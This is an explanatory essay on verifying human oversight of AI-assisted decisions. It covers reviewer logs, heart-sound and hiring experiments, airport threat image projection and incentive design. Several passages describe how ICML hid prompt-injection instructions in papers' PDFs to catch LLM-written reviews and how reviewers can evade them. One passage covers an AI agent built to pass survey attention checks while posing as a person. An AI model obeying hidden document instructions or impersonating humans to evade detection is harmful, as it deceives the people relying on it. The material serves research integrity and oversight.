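Better records take time to write. If the ride-hailing company receives 200 fraud signals a day and each written reason takes two minutes, its reviewers will spend almost seven hours a day writing. That time seems justified when a mistake costs someone their income, but not for a routine internal memo.

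Software could instead record which pages a reviewer opened, how long she stayed on each and where she moved the mouse. This takes none of her time, but it gives her employer a detailed account of how she works. The employer could then use the data, which was collected to prove that reviews were careful, to press her to work faster, much as Cigna pressed Debby Day to raise her score.

Such a log may also shift blame from the company to the reviewer. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), a summary of responses to its draft, reports that several respondents asked how an organisation could avoid making the reviewer responsible for the whole decision process. If the company gives a reviewer three minutes for a file that needs ten, a log of her actions will show that she skipped pages. The log can show that the company caused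 this only if it also records her caseload and allotted time.

Logs of reviewers' activity are personal data too, so in the EU the GDPR limits what an employer may collect and for what purposes. An employer that dismissed reviewers automatically for opening too few pages would face the same Article 22 claim that Uber faced.

Janssen's argument helps here because much of the missing information is not about the reviewer's behaviour. The company can record the evidence shown on her screen, her powers, the caseload and when the decision took effect without tracking her mouse movements. Written reasons reveal something about her work, but she chooses what to write and can use them later to explain her decision.

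Page-level records are harder to replace, since they can show that nobody opened the decisive document. The company could collect them for a random sample of cases, tell reviewers it does so, and let only auditors see them. If a reviewer skipped the evidence in one case out of ten, a sample of thirty would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one such case. That would be enough to reveal a habit, but it would be of little use to a driver whose case was not sampled, because she needs to know whether anyone examined the evidence against her.

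## Peer reviewers who were meant to work without AI

A page log can show that a reviewer opened the decisive document, but she may then have pasted it into a chatbot and asked for an answer. In 2026 the organisers of a scientific conference found a way to detect some such cases. Their reviewers were judging research papers, so this was not human oversight of AI. It is still relevant because the reviewers had all agreed to do the work, yet language models helped write hundreds of their reviews.

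### Two rules for reviewers

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) chooses papers by peer review, in which researchers assess one another's work. An author designated as a paper's reciprocal reviewer must review other submissions in return.

ICML set two policies for 2026 on reviewers' use of language models. The conservative policy forbade it at every stage, apart from inadvertent use through tools such as search engines and spell checkers. The permissive policy let reviewers use a model to understand a paper or polish their wording, but not to assess the paper's strengths and weaknesses or to write the review. Reviewers stated a preference, and the organisers then assigned each of them a policy. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to follow the conservative one.

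### Hidden instructions in the papers

The organisers adapted a method from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). In each paper's PDF, they hid an instruction that a person would not see but a language model processing the file would. One way to do this is with white text on a white background. Another is to use a special font, so that a reader sees an ordinary line about the conference while the underlying text is an instruction to the model on how to begin its review.

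The instruction was for the model to include two phrases, which the organisers had drawn at random for that paper from a list of 170,000. If a reviewer uploaded the PDF and pasted the model's answer into the review form, both phrases would usually appear in the review. The organisers searched each review for its paper's two phrases.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) is the organisers' account of the results. Under the conservative policy, they found 795 reviews by 506 reviewers that had involved a language model, about 1 percent of all reviews at the conference. A person checked every flagged review before the organisers penalised anyone, mainly to make sure that the reviewer had not simply noticed the hidden text and mentioned it. The organisers don't say how many flags this check overturned.

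The organisers deleted the 795 reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of all submissions. The rejected papers belonged to 398 reciprocal reviewers. The other 108 of the 506 reviewers were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission. The first announcement wrongly linked the rejected papers to all 506, and the organisers corrected it about a week later.

### The chance of a false accusation

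A list of 170,000 phrases contains about 14.4 billion possible pairs. A review written without AI that happens to use m phrases from the list contains m(m − 1)/2 of these pairs. The organisers drew each paper's pair at random, independently of what the reviewer would write, so the chance of a false flag is the number of pairs in the review divided by 14.4 billion. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), a paper on the conference's experiment, reports roughly 53,000 reviews under the conservative policy.

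| Listed phrases in each review | Pairs | Chance of wrongly flagging one review | Chance of wrongly flagging any of 53,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 in 14.4 billion | about 1 in 270,000 |
| 8 | 28 | 1 in 520 million | about 1 in 9,700 |
| 30 | 435 | 1 in 33 million | about 1 in 630 |

Agarwal and colleagues calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that they had wrongly flagged at least one review. They don't explain the calculation, but their result is close to the figure in the row for eight phrases.

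A short list of terms would have produced too many false accusations. Rao, Kumar and colleagues also tried a list of 1,000 rare technical terms, with one term for each paper. They searched about 38,000 reviews from earlier conferences, where their hidden instructions had not been used, and about 0.4 percent contained a randomly chosen term by chance. At that rate, a conference that flagged every match among 53,000 honest reviews would make more than 200 false accusations. The researchers' full method avoids this by setting aside reviews and terms that produce too many chance matches.

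Software that judges whether a text sounds like AI may repeatedly flag the same person because she naturally writes that way, even if its average error rate is low. Her style makes little difference when the check looks for random phrases instead.

The calculation rules out coincidence, but it doesn't show how much of the work the model did. A reviewer who read the paper closely and then had a model rewrite her notes with the PDF attached could trigger the same flag as one who didn't read it. The organisers accept this, and say they are not judging the quality of the reviews or anyone's intentions.

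Most of the 506 reviewers probably used a model for only some of their reviews, or edited some of the answers enough to remove a phrase. Only 51 of them had flags on more than half of their reviews, and the organisers removed those 51 from the reviewer pool. If a reviewer pasted in a model's answer for all four of her papers, and each answer had an 80 percent chance of containing both phrases, the test would flag at least three of the four about 82 percent of the time.

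### Why 795 is a minimum

The test could flag a review only if the reviewer gave the PDF to a model, the model followed the hidden instruction, and both phrases remained in the final review. In the organisers' trials shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80 percent of the time. If models followed it in 80 percent of cases and half of the reviewers who used them then lost at least one phrase when rewriting the text, the 795 flagged reviews would imply about 2,000 reviews for which someone gave the PDF to a model. That estimate excludes reviewers who typed a question about the paper without uploading it.

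The organisers ran the same search on about 34,000 reviews under the permissive policy, where a match carried no penalty. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* reports that the search flagged 2.9 percent of them, compared with 1.5 percent under the conservative policy. That seems low, since reviewers under the permissive policy were allowed to give papers to a model, and many probably did so without the phrases ending up in their reviews. Rao, Kumar and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 15.8 percent of reviews at another machine-learning conference in 2024 had help from AI, though that estimate lacks the same protection against false flags.

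The ban may account for only part of the apparent halving in AI use. Many reviewers had chosen their policy, and those who preferred a ban probably used AI less to begin with. Those who broke the ban also had more reason to edit out the evidence.

### What happens once reviewers know

News of the hidden instructions was public for almost all of the review period, so the 506 were presumably the careless or uninformed ones. A reviewer who knows the method can search the PDF for hidden text, delete it, or tell the model to ignore it.

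Publicity lowers the test's recall. It doesn't make false accusations more likely, because nobody can guess which phrases belong to which paper. If next year's organisers find 200 AI-written reviews, fewer reviewers may have used a model, or more may have learned to remove the phrases. The insurer has the same difficulty interpreting a fall in its flag rate.

Rao, Kumar and colleagues tested some ways around the method and found it fairly robust. When a second model paraphrased a review, a marker made of an invented citation survived at least 94 percent of the time, though one made of a fixed opening sentence never did. They also considered a reviewer who cuts off the last page, where the instruction usually sat. When they moved the instruction to an earlier page, the model followed it only 46 percent of the time in one test and 21 percent in another.

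These were models from 2025 or earlier. The hidden instructions are a form of prompt injection, which AI developers are trying to make their models resist. In the tests Anthropic commissioned of its coding agent, every prompt injection failed. If chatbots become equally resistant, they will ignore the organisers' instructions too.

NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, used hidden instructions in 2026 and tried to keep the details secret. It told The Transmitter that discussing the instructions would make them less effective (*Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026), but reviewers had already found some. One of the reported phrases is "The claims of the paper", which a person could easily write unprompted. Sara Atito, a researcher, said she saw the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed. If the phrases were the same in every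 paper, the calculation for ICML would not apply, and NeurIPS would need some other protection against false accusations.

### Objections to the penalties

Sören Auer, a computer scientist who reviewed for NeurIPS, objects to the trap itself. "You do not build a healthy reviewing culture by treating your reviewers as suspects," he wrote. ICML's organisers also appeal to trust, but they argue that reviewers damage it when they break a rule they agreed to. Their case is stronger than it would be at most workplaces, because their reviewers accepted the ban when a permissive option existed. NeurIPS forbids all its reviewers to upload papers to chatbots, so Auer's objection has more force there.

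A second complaint is that the penalties will backfire. Briefly's *Major conference catches illicit AI use*, a summary of a report in Nature, quotes a critic in Lausanne who expects reviewers to avoid the policies that ban AI and instead have models write their reviews. This seems plausible, and it would leave fewer reviewers for authors who want their work judged without AI. ICML limits the problem by requiring reviewers who demand the conservative policy for their own papers to be willing to follow it when they review.

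The penalty was also uneven. Rejecting a paper punishes its co-authors for a review they did not write, while the 108 detected reviewers with no paper at stake lost only their reviews and, in some cases, their place in the pool. ICML had warned that reviewers who broke their assigned policy could have their own submissions rejected, so the penalty was not an unfair surprise. But the warning didn't help co-authors who had no way to supervise the reviewer.

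Atito objects that conferences blame reviewers because they are the visible point of failure, when peer review has larger problems. Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, replies that researchers gave the approach "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviewers who pasted in AI-generated text without effort. Shah helped invent the method, so his impression of its popularity is not independent. Some of the penalised reviewers wrote to the organisers to admit the violation.

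Hidden text can also harm innocent authors. Auer converted a paper into a Word document, saw the instructions, and rejected the paper because he thought its authors had planted them to manipulate AI reviewers, as some authors have done. He withdrew the rejection when he found similar text in a second paper. NeurIPS says it tells reviewers who notice the prompts not to penalise the paper.

### Survey answers from an AI agent

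Researchers who run online surveys use attention checks to catch people who click through without reading. These are questions whose correct answer is obvious to anyone who reads them, such as an instruction to choose a particular option. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent to test whether such checks still show that a person is present.

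One part of the agent read the survey page and entered the answers. The other was a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which was given an invented identity with an age, income, education and home state, and kept its earlier answers in memory. The agent waited for a realistic reading time, moved the mouse as a person would, and typed answers one key at a time, with errors and corrections.

Westwood gave the AI respondent 20 attention checks from published research and ran each 300 times. It made ten errors in these 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8 percent. When Westwood instructed humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, it always typed 17. It also declined 97.7 percent of the tasks that are easy for a model but hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution. Its written opinions varied with its invented identity, and the least educated characters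 made more than three times as many spelling mistakes as those with a college degree.

This shows what an agent can do but doesn't measure how many survey answers come from agents. ResearchDMR objects that passing isolated checks is much easier than maintaining an account on a survey platform that tracks people's devices and behaviour over time. Prolific, which recruits survey participants and has a commercial interest in the result, tested its own detector. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that the detector correctly identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people.

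Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* because they compared online respondents with 211 people who took the survey in person. They tried 12 tests and kept the five that best separated people from agents. Of the in-person respondents, 2.4 percent failed at least one of the five. On seven online platforms, the share ranged from 6 percent at Prolific to 41 percent at Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some of the online failures may have come from people who looked up answers or pasted text.

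The best single test measured typing, including speed, rhythm and pasting. None of the people in the room failed it, and it caught every agent that worked alone without advance knowledge of the tests. However, one designer who knew all the tests and could practise against them built an agent that evaded every test it attempted. That agent cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, so nobody would use it to make money from surveys.

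### What a typed reason still proves

That cost would not protect the insurer. Marsh is paid to be there and has her own login, so she needs no agent to impersonate her. She can paste the claim file into a chatbot and copy out the answer, and Zhang and colleagues warn that their tests may miss people who use AI to help with their own answers. If she reads the chatbot's answer on her phone and types it in herself, her typing rhythm will still be human. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) reports that 45 percent of participants in a pilot study tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Copying text is an easy first step towards using AI, but these attempts do not prove that the participants used it.

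Marsh's note about page 41 was the best evidence in her log entry that she had examined the file, but a language model with access to the file could write the same note. An auditor can open page 41 and confirm that the correction was right, so the note is still useful evidence about the decision, but it no longer shows that Marsh read the page. An attention check in her queue would not show it either, and planted errors test whether somebody catches a fault without identifying who did.

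An insurer that only wants accurate summaries might not mind if Marsh had a chatbot review them, though it could run the second model itself and save most of Marsh's salary. But if a law requires a person to analyse the evidence, as California's rules on significant decisions do for a business that claims human involvement, a chatbot's analysis under Marsh's name would not meet the requirement. The analysis also would not be an independent check if Marsh used the model that wrote the summary.

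The insurer could hide random phrases in the files that reviewers open, as ICML did, but it would then be altering documents that a court might need, and its own software might follow the hidden instructions. A clear rule on which uses of AI are allowed would be a better start. The insurer could adapt ICML's permissive policy, letting a reviewer ask a model what a plumbing term means but not whether the claim is covered. The log could then record which tools the reviewer used, although she would be reporting this herself.

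An auditor could also pick a few decisions from the past day or two, recent enough for an honest reviewer to remember, and ask Marsh to explain them in person with the claim file but no chatbot. Someone who had read the plumber's report should be able to find page 41 and say why it mattered. The auditor would have to ask without notice, because Marsh could prepare if she knew which cases were coming.

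## Physicians checking an AI that was made less accurate

An interview could establish that Marsh had read the plumber's report, but a reviewer can examine the evidence herself and still accept a wrong answer. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 48 participants with medical training classified recorded heart sounds with the help of an AI whose answers became steadily worse. The participants could freely overrule the AI and rejected many of its wrong answers, but few noticed that it was failing.

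### Forty heart sounds

Each participant listened through headphones to 40 recordings and classified each one as normal or abnormal. They could replay a recording as often as they liked, and the screen showed two pictures of the sound. The AI recommended one of the two answers, and the researchers told participants that it had been 96 percent accurate in validation tests.

In fact the researchers had edited the recommendations by hand. The recordings came in four blocks of ten. The recommendations were right for nine recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block, the pictures also came from different recordings than the sound, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

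The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups of 24. One group saw the AI's recommendation before hearing the sound. The other group first had to classify the sound and rate their confidence, and could change their answer after seeing the recommendation. The second group's initial answers showed how well people did without the AI.

Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. In the first block, participants were less accurate than the AI, which was right 90 percent of the time. In the other three blocks, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than the unaided first answers. The accuracy of those first answers did not fall significantly.

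Whether this counts as successful oversight depends on the comparison. The AI alone would have misclassified every recording in the last block, and the participants prevented more than half of those errors. But compared with a physician working without AI, using the AI made the diagnoses worse in three of the four blocks.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said so. Both counts are surprisingly low, given that participants had rejected 58 percent of the AI's recommendations in the last block, where every correct answer contradicted the AI. Their average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale.

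### Why judging first is a popular remedy

A person who sees the AI's answer first may look mainly for evidence that supports it. If she must commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, she has to examine the case herself, and she can then compare the two answers. DOCUEVAL, the document evaluation tool, also uses this order. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend this order for the same reason and because it leaves a record that auditors can study.

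Earlier research partly supports the idea. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites experiments on single decisions in which methods of making people think first reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations of the AI's answer did. Explanations helped only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem alone. But the paper also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations.

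Judging first did not improve accuracy in the heart-sound study either. In the last block, the group that judged first got 52 percent right, compared with 65 percent for the group that saw the AI's answer first. Calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, the 95 percent confidence interval for this difference runs from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. This is weak evidence that judging first lowers accuracy, but it makes a large benefit in that block unlikely.

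Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves more readily than they doubted the AI. In the group that judged first, participants' confidence in their first answers fell from block to block, even though the accuracy of those answers held steady. Their confidence also fell faster than their trust in the AI.

Deferring to the AI was also reasonable, given what the researchers had told the physicians. Suppose a physician classifies 80 percent of recordings correctly on her own and believes that the AI is right 96 percent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, she should expect to disagree with the AI on about 22 recordings in 100 and the AI to be right on about 19 of those, so she should usually change her answer. When the AI is actually right only half the time, they disagree on about 50 recordings in 100 and she is right on about 40 of those, so changing her answer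 usually replaces a correct classification with a wrong one.

The result is therefore evidence against the version of the remedy in which the reviewer judges first and then decides alone whether to switch to the AI's answer. The first judgment may still be useful, since participants' first answers were better than their final ones in the last three blocks. Whenever the physician and the AI disagree, a hospital could send the recording to a second physician who has seen neither answer. With a reliable AI, roughly a quarter of the recordings would need a second reading, which would be expensive for a routine test.

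### How far the result applies

The experiment tested one skill in a laboratory, where participants had no patient to examine and no other clinical information. Of the 48 participants, 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were doctors still training in a specialty, and only 11 were experienced physicians. Adjusting for experience did not change the result, but a sample this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

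In the experiment, the AI went from 90 percent accuracy to zero within 40 recordings. Real faults may be subtler, or come and go, which would make them harder to notice. They are also usually much rarer, so reviewers have less reason to stay alert. However, a physician in a clinic might learn from later tests that the AI had been wrong, whereas participants never learned during the experiment which of their answers were correct.

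Every participant met the blocks in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed to the decline. It is unlikely to be the main cause, because the accuracy of the first answers stayed steady. The last block's results are harder to explain, because the researchers changed the AI's accuracy and mismatched the pictures at the same time.

Experience may help more than this study could show. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

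### A good AI and a biased one

Assessing a case before consulting the AI made little difference when the AI was good. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, reports a randomised trial in which 70 American clinicians worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4. Those who consulted it from the start scored 85 percent, and those who first wrote down their own assessment scored 82 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. On final diagnosis and next steps, however, those who consulted the AI from the start scored about nine points higher.

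The second group averaged 75 percent before consulting the AI, so its advice helped. After they saw the advice, their scores on diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Changing an answer to match the AI's generally helped in this trial but hurt in the last block of heart sounds, and people in both studies were unable to tell from a single answer which situation they were in.

Clinicians in the trial pasted their assessment into the AI together with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering their assessment, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so. If the clinician's answer influences the AI's, agreement between them is weaker evidence that both are right. Software can prevent this by withholding the clinician's assessment until the AI has finished its answer.

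The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger test of human oversight of a biased AI. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each professional made 12 choices between pairs of applicants for a job or loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier taken a test of arithmetic or of trustworthiness with money, and the professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

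About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the biased one. They slightly favoured women without AI, but this preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

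These reviewers followed the AI too little, which seems to contradict the heart-sound study. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to take a machine's advice algorithm aversion. Unlike the failing heart-sound AI, the generic AI predicted performance well on the data the researchers had trained it on, and the fault participants had to resist was unfairness.

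In both experiments, people adjusted poorly to the quality of the advice. The professionals often overrode the AI, but its bias still changed which applicants they chose, so their frequent overrides were not proof of good oversight. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Reviewers of heart sounds had the same difficulty, and more effort on a single case would not have removed it.

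### What a log of these reviews would contain

A detailed log of the heart-sound study would have looked excellent. For each recording, it could have shown a named person with medical training, how many times she replayed the sound, her confidence and her final answer. For half the participants, it would also have included a judgment made before they saw the AI's. People may use a log entry to support four claims: that the person responded, examined the material, could change the result and was able to notice an error. The first three would have been true in this study, but the fourth was often false, and the log would not have shown this.

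The reviews were substantive, but many of the decisions were still wrong. An auditor who checked only how carefully each participant worked would have approved them.

The same log could have revealed the failure to someone who compared the answers of many reviewers. Suppose each of the 24 people who judged first was right about 80 percent of the recordings unaided, and that their errors were unrelated to the AI's. Their first answers would then have contradicted the AI about this often:

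| Block | AI's correct answers out of 10 | Disagreements per person | Disagreements among 240 first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.6 | 62 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.4 | 106 |
| 3 | 5 | 5.0 | 120 |
| 4 | 0 | 8.0 | 192 |

If the AI had been 96 percent accurate, as advertised, each block would have had about 54 disagreements. A control chart like the insurer's would have had an upper limit of about 73, so it would have raised an alarm in the second block. A single physician would have had much more trouble noticing the problem, because two extra disagreements in ten recordings could easily be chance.

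Disagreements could also rise because the cases had become harder or the physicians were making more mistakes. Still, the comparison is a good reason to log first judgments, even if making them does not improve final decisions. Schlicker and colleagues likewise think that hospitals and developers, which can track results across many patients, may be better placed to detect such failures than a physician treating patients under time pressure.

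### Whether reviewers lose the skill they need

Comparing answers in this way works only while reviewers can still judge a case unaided. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that long use of AI erodes this ability ("oversight degrades the overseer"). When an AI does the work, people practise less and may lose the knowledge they need to recognise its mistakes, and new staff may never acquire that knowledge. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because operators have to take over in the most difficult cases after automation has left them with less practice.

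Mitchell and colleagues add that tired reviewers could also make the AI worse. Developers often train models on users' reactions, so if reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident, simplified answers that are even harder to check. This is plausible, but they have not measured it.

The most direct evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors whose clinics had introduced AI to help detect adenomas. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 percent before the clinics introduced AI to 22.4 percent afterwards. If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors missed adenomas in about 60 more patients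 per 1,000.

Critics replied that the groups differed in ways that affect how many adenomas doctors find. The study also did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths. Doctors who had become less skilled would be expected to find fewer adenomas per examination and fewer advanced growths, but neither measure fell significantly. The study is therefore a reason to measure the effect properly, but it does not establish that AI caused the decline.

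Mitchell and colleagues also cite less direct evidence. One study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is a different task from checking an AI's work. They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission in the middle of a long series of actions. That difference explains why reviewing agents is harder but does not show that reviewers get worse at it over the years.

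The heart-sound study was too short to test the argument. Unaided accuracy did not fall over the 40 recordings, though confidence did. The loss of confidence may still matter, because an unsure reviewer is more likely to defer to the AI.

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies including regular work without AI, rotation between assisted and unassisted tasks, and an end to output targets that discourage careful checking. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that making their own judgment first may also help physicians keep their diagnostic skill, although it takes longer. If so, it could be worth doing even where it doesn't improve the decision at hand. Nobody yet knows how much practice is enough. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) lists among the open questions how long the ability to check lasts and how long an organisation needs to rebuild it.

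The insurer could start by measuring Marsh's accuracy without the model. In one claim out of twenty, she could work out the cause of the damage from the file alone, before seeing any summary, and a colleague could establish the right answer separately. After several months, the results would show whether her unaided accuracy was falling. Her ordinary review log can't show this because it covers only claims in which she had the model's help. Working without the model would also keep some of her skill in use.

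## Planted errors as a test of reviewers

Measuring how well Marsh works without the model takes a colleague's time, because somebody has to establish the right answer for each claim. The insurer can avoid most of that work by putting a mistake in a summary it knows is correct and seeing whether she notices. Airports test their security staff similarly, and psychologists have studied whether such tests also help people find real threats.

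### A weapon that exists only on the screen

Airport screeners look for weapons and bombs in X-ray images of bags. Threat image projection (TIP) software occasionally adds a stored picture of a threat to the image of a passenger's real bag. A screener who reports the threat learns immediately that it was a test, and the software logs the result. Many countries require TIP, which has so far been used mainly to train screeners and monitor their work (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training. The British company QinetiQ says in *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* that it has supported the UK's regulated use of TIP for cabin baggage for over 20 years.

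Because the airport knows the right answer to every test, it can track its catch rate over a shift, which it could not do from a log of bags cleared per hour. *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss aviation security research centre CASRA, describes a study of TIP records in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. Detection first dropped by 2 percent, then fell faster as the shift went on.

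It is less certain that TIP helps screeners find real weapons. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted TIP, compared with airports that did not, and screeners found the work more engaging. However, the airports that adopted TIP may also have differed in training or staffing. The United States classifies TIP performance data, so outside researchers can check little of this. The best public evidence comes from laboratories.

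### Why people miss rare targets

People tend to overlook what they are searching for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for tools among other objects in noisy images, and varied how many of the images contained a tool. The same research group later used X-rays of luggage. In WBUR's (2011) example of the result, a typical searcher misses about twice as many of 20 bags containing weapons when they are in a stack of 1,000 as when the same bags are in a stack of 40.

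The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* summarises a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed more cancers in the clinic than when they saw the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. North American screening finds only three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports data from Airport Scanner, a phone game with 78 kinds of forbidden item, 30 of which almost never appeared.

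| Task | Missed when common | Missed when rare |
|---|---|---|
| Tools in noisy images | 7% (in half the images) | 30% (in 1% of images) |
| Weapons in luggage X-rays | about 20% (in half the bags) | 40 to 45% (in 2% of bags) |
| Cancers in mammograms | 12% (set with many cancers) | 30% (clinic) |
| Forbidden items in Airport Scanner | 8% (shown more than 1% of the time) | 73% (shown less than 0.15% of the time) |

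In the game, the rarest items may also have been the hardest to recognise, but that can't explain the results in the first three rows, where people searched for the same kinds of target in both conditions.

Some misses are slips by people who have got used to pressing "nothing there". *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that letting people correct their last answer removes the effect in easy searches but not in difficult ones. In difficult searches, people seem to stop looking sooner or to want stronger evidence before they report a target. Forcing them to wait before answering does not solve this, which is another reason to doubt that a minimum review time would help Marsh. Experiments with a second searcher have had mixed results, and in one of them the two people tended to miss the same targets.

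All these studies concern pictures, and Marsh reads text. If the effect carries over, the share of her flagged summaries that are bad matters. Errors are hardly rare if a quarter of those summaries are bad, but they are if only 1 or 8 percent are. Better flagging could then give Marsh fewer summaries to read and would probably help her catch more of the bad ones.

### Whether planted targets help people find real ones

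Wolfe's group tried seven ways to reduce people's tendency to miss rare targets, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one increased detection. In that test, participants searched 1,000 luggage X-rays, of which 2 percent contained a weapon. At intervals, the researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 extra images, half of which contained a weapon, and told participants after each extra image whether they had been right. Misses among the 1,000 fell to the level seen when weapons are common, but participants also raised more false alarms.

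In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) then tested professionals, who checked five sets of bags. Weapons were common only in the fourth set. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners detected a larger share of the weapons in that set, and the improvement lasted into the fifth, where weapons were rare again. Chen and Howe note that such gains wear off within a few dozen images.

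Becker and colleagues scattered the planted targets through the task instead, as TIP does. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained one. For 50 of the students, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T and showed the answer after each. The other 52 students got their 50 extra displays in a single block, and only half of those contained a T. Both groups found more of the real targets than they did without the extra displays, and neither raised more false alarms.

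Later experiments had two possible targets, a T and an O. In one with 81 students, one letter made up 80 percent of the planted targets and the other 20 percent. Detection of real targets matching the common letter rose from 70.5 to 78.9 percent. For the other letter, it rose from 66.9 to 69.9 percent, which could be due to chance. In another experiment, detection did not improve for a letter that the researchers never planted. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had met most often, which may explain these results. If the insurer planted only wrong dollar amounts, Marsh might therefore get better at checking amounts but no better at noticing a missing plumber's report.

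Chen and Howe found a more serious drawback in simulated breast screening. Participants looked for faint discs with fuzzy edges, which represented malignant tumours and appeared in 4 percent of images. The researchers compared the local practice of having two people read every image with a system in which one person read each image, with enough planted tumours that 44 percent of all images contained one. Planting increased detection but nearly tripled false alarms, to about 20 percent, because it made participants more willing to report tumours without making them better at recognising them.

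Psychologists separate these two changes with a measure of sensitivity,

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A reviewer who catches 70 percent of bad items and wrongly rejects 7 percent of good ones has a d′ of about 2. So does one who catches 88 percent and wrongly rejects 20 percent. A manager who saw only the catch rates would think the second reviewer much more perceptive.

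Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Their experiment had only 14 initial readers, mostly students, and the two systems also differed in how many people read each image, so it is weak evidence about the effect of planted cases alone. The experiment is still a good reason to count wrongful rejections from the start.

### Paying someone who has nothing to find

A reviewer also needs a reason to check. The economist David Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, considers how to pay a monitor when only the monitor knows whether he has checked anything. In an example from the 2010 working version, Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the till with the bills each night. Bob can skip the count if she pays him a flat wage, and if she pays him only for reporting a mismatch, he can report one every night without counting.

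Rahman's solution is for Ann to secretly take money from the till on some nights. When she has taken money, she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch. When she hasn't, she pays him only if he reports none. Suppose counting costs Bob $5 worth of effort and Ann takes money on one night in ten. His average gain per night, after subtracting that effort, depends on how much she pays for each correct report:

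| Ann's payment | Bob counts and tells the truth | Always says "no mismatch" | Always says "mismatch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 for any report | $15 | $20 | $20 |
| $20 for a correct report | $15 | $18 | $2 |
| $6.67 for a correct "no mismatch", $60 for a correct "mismatch" | $7 | $6 | $6 |

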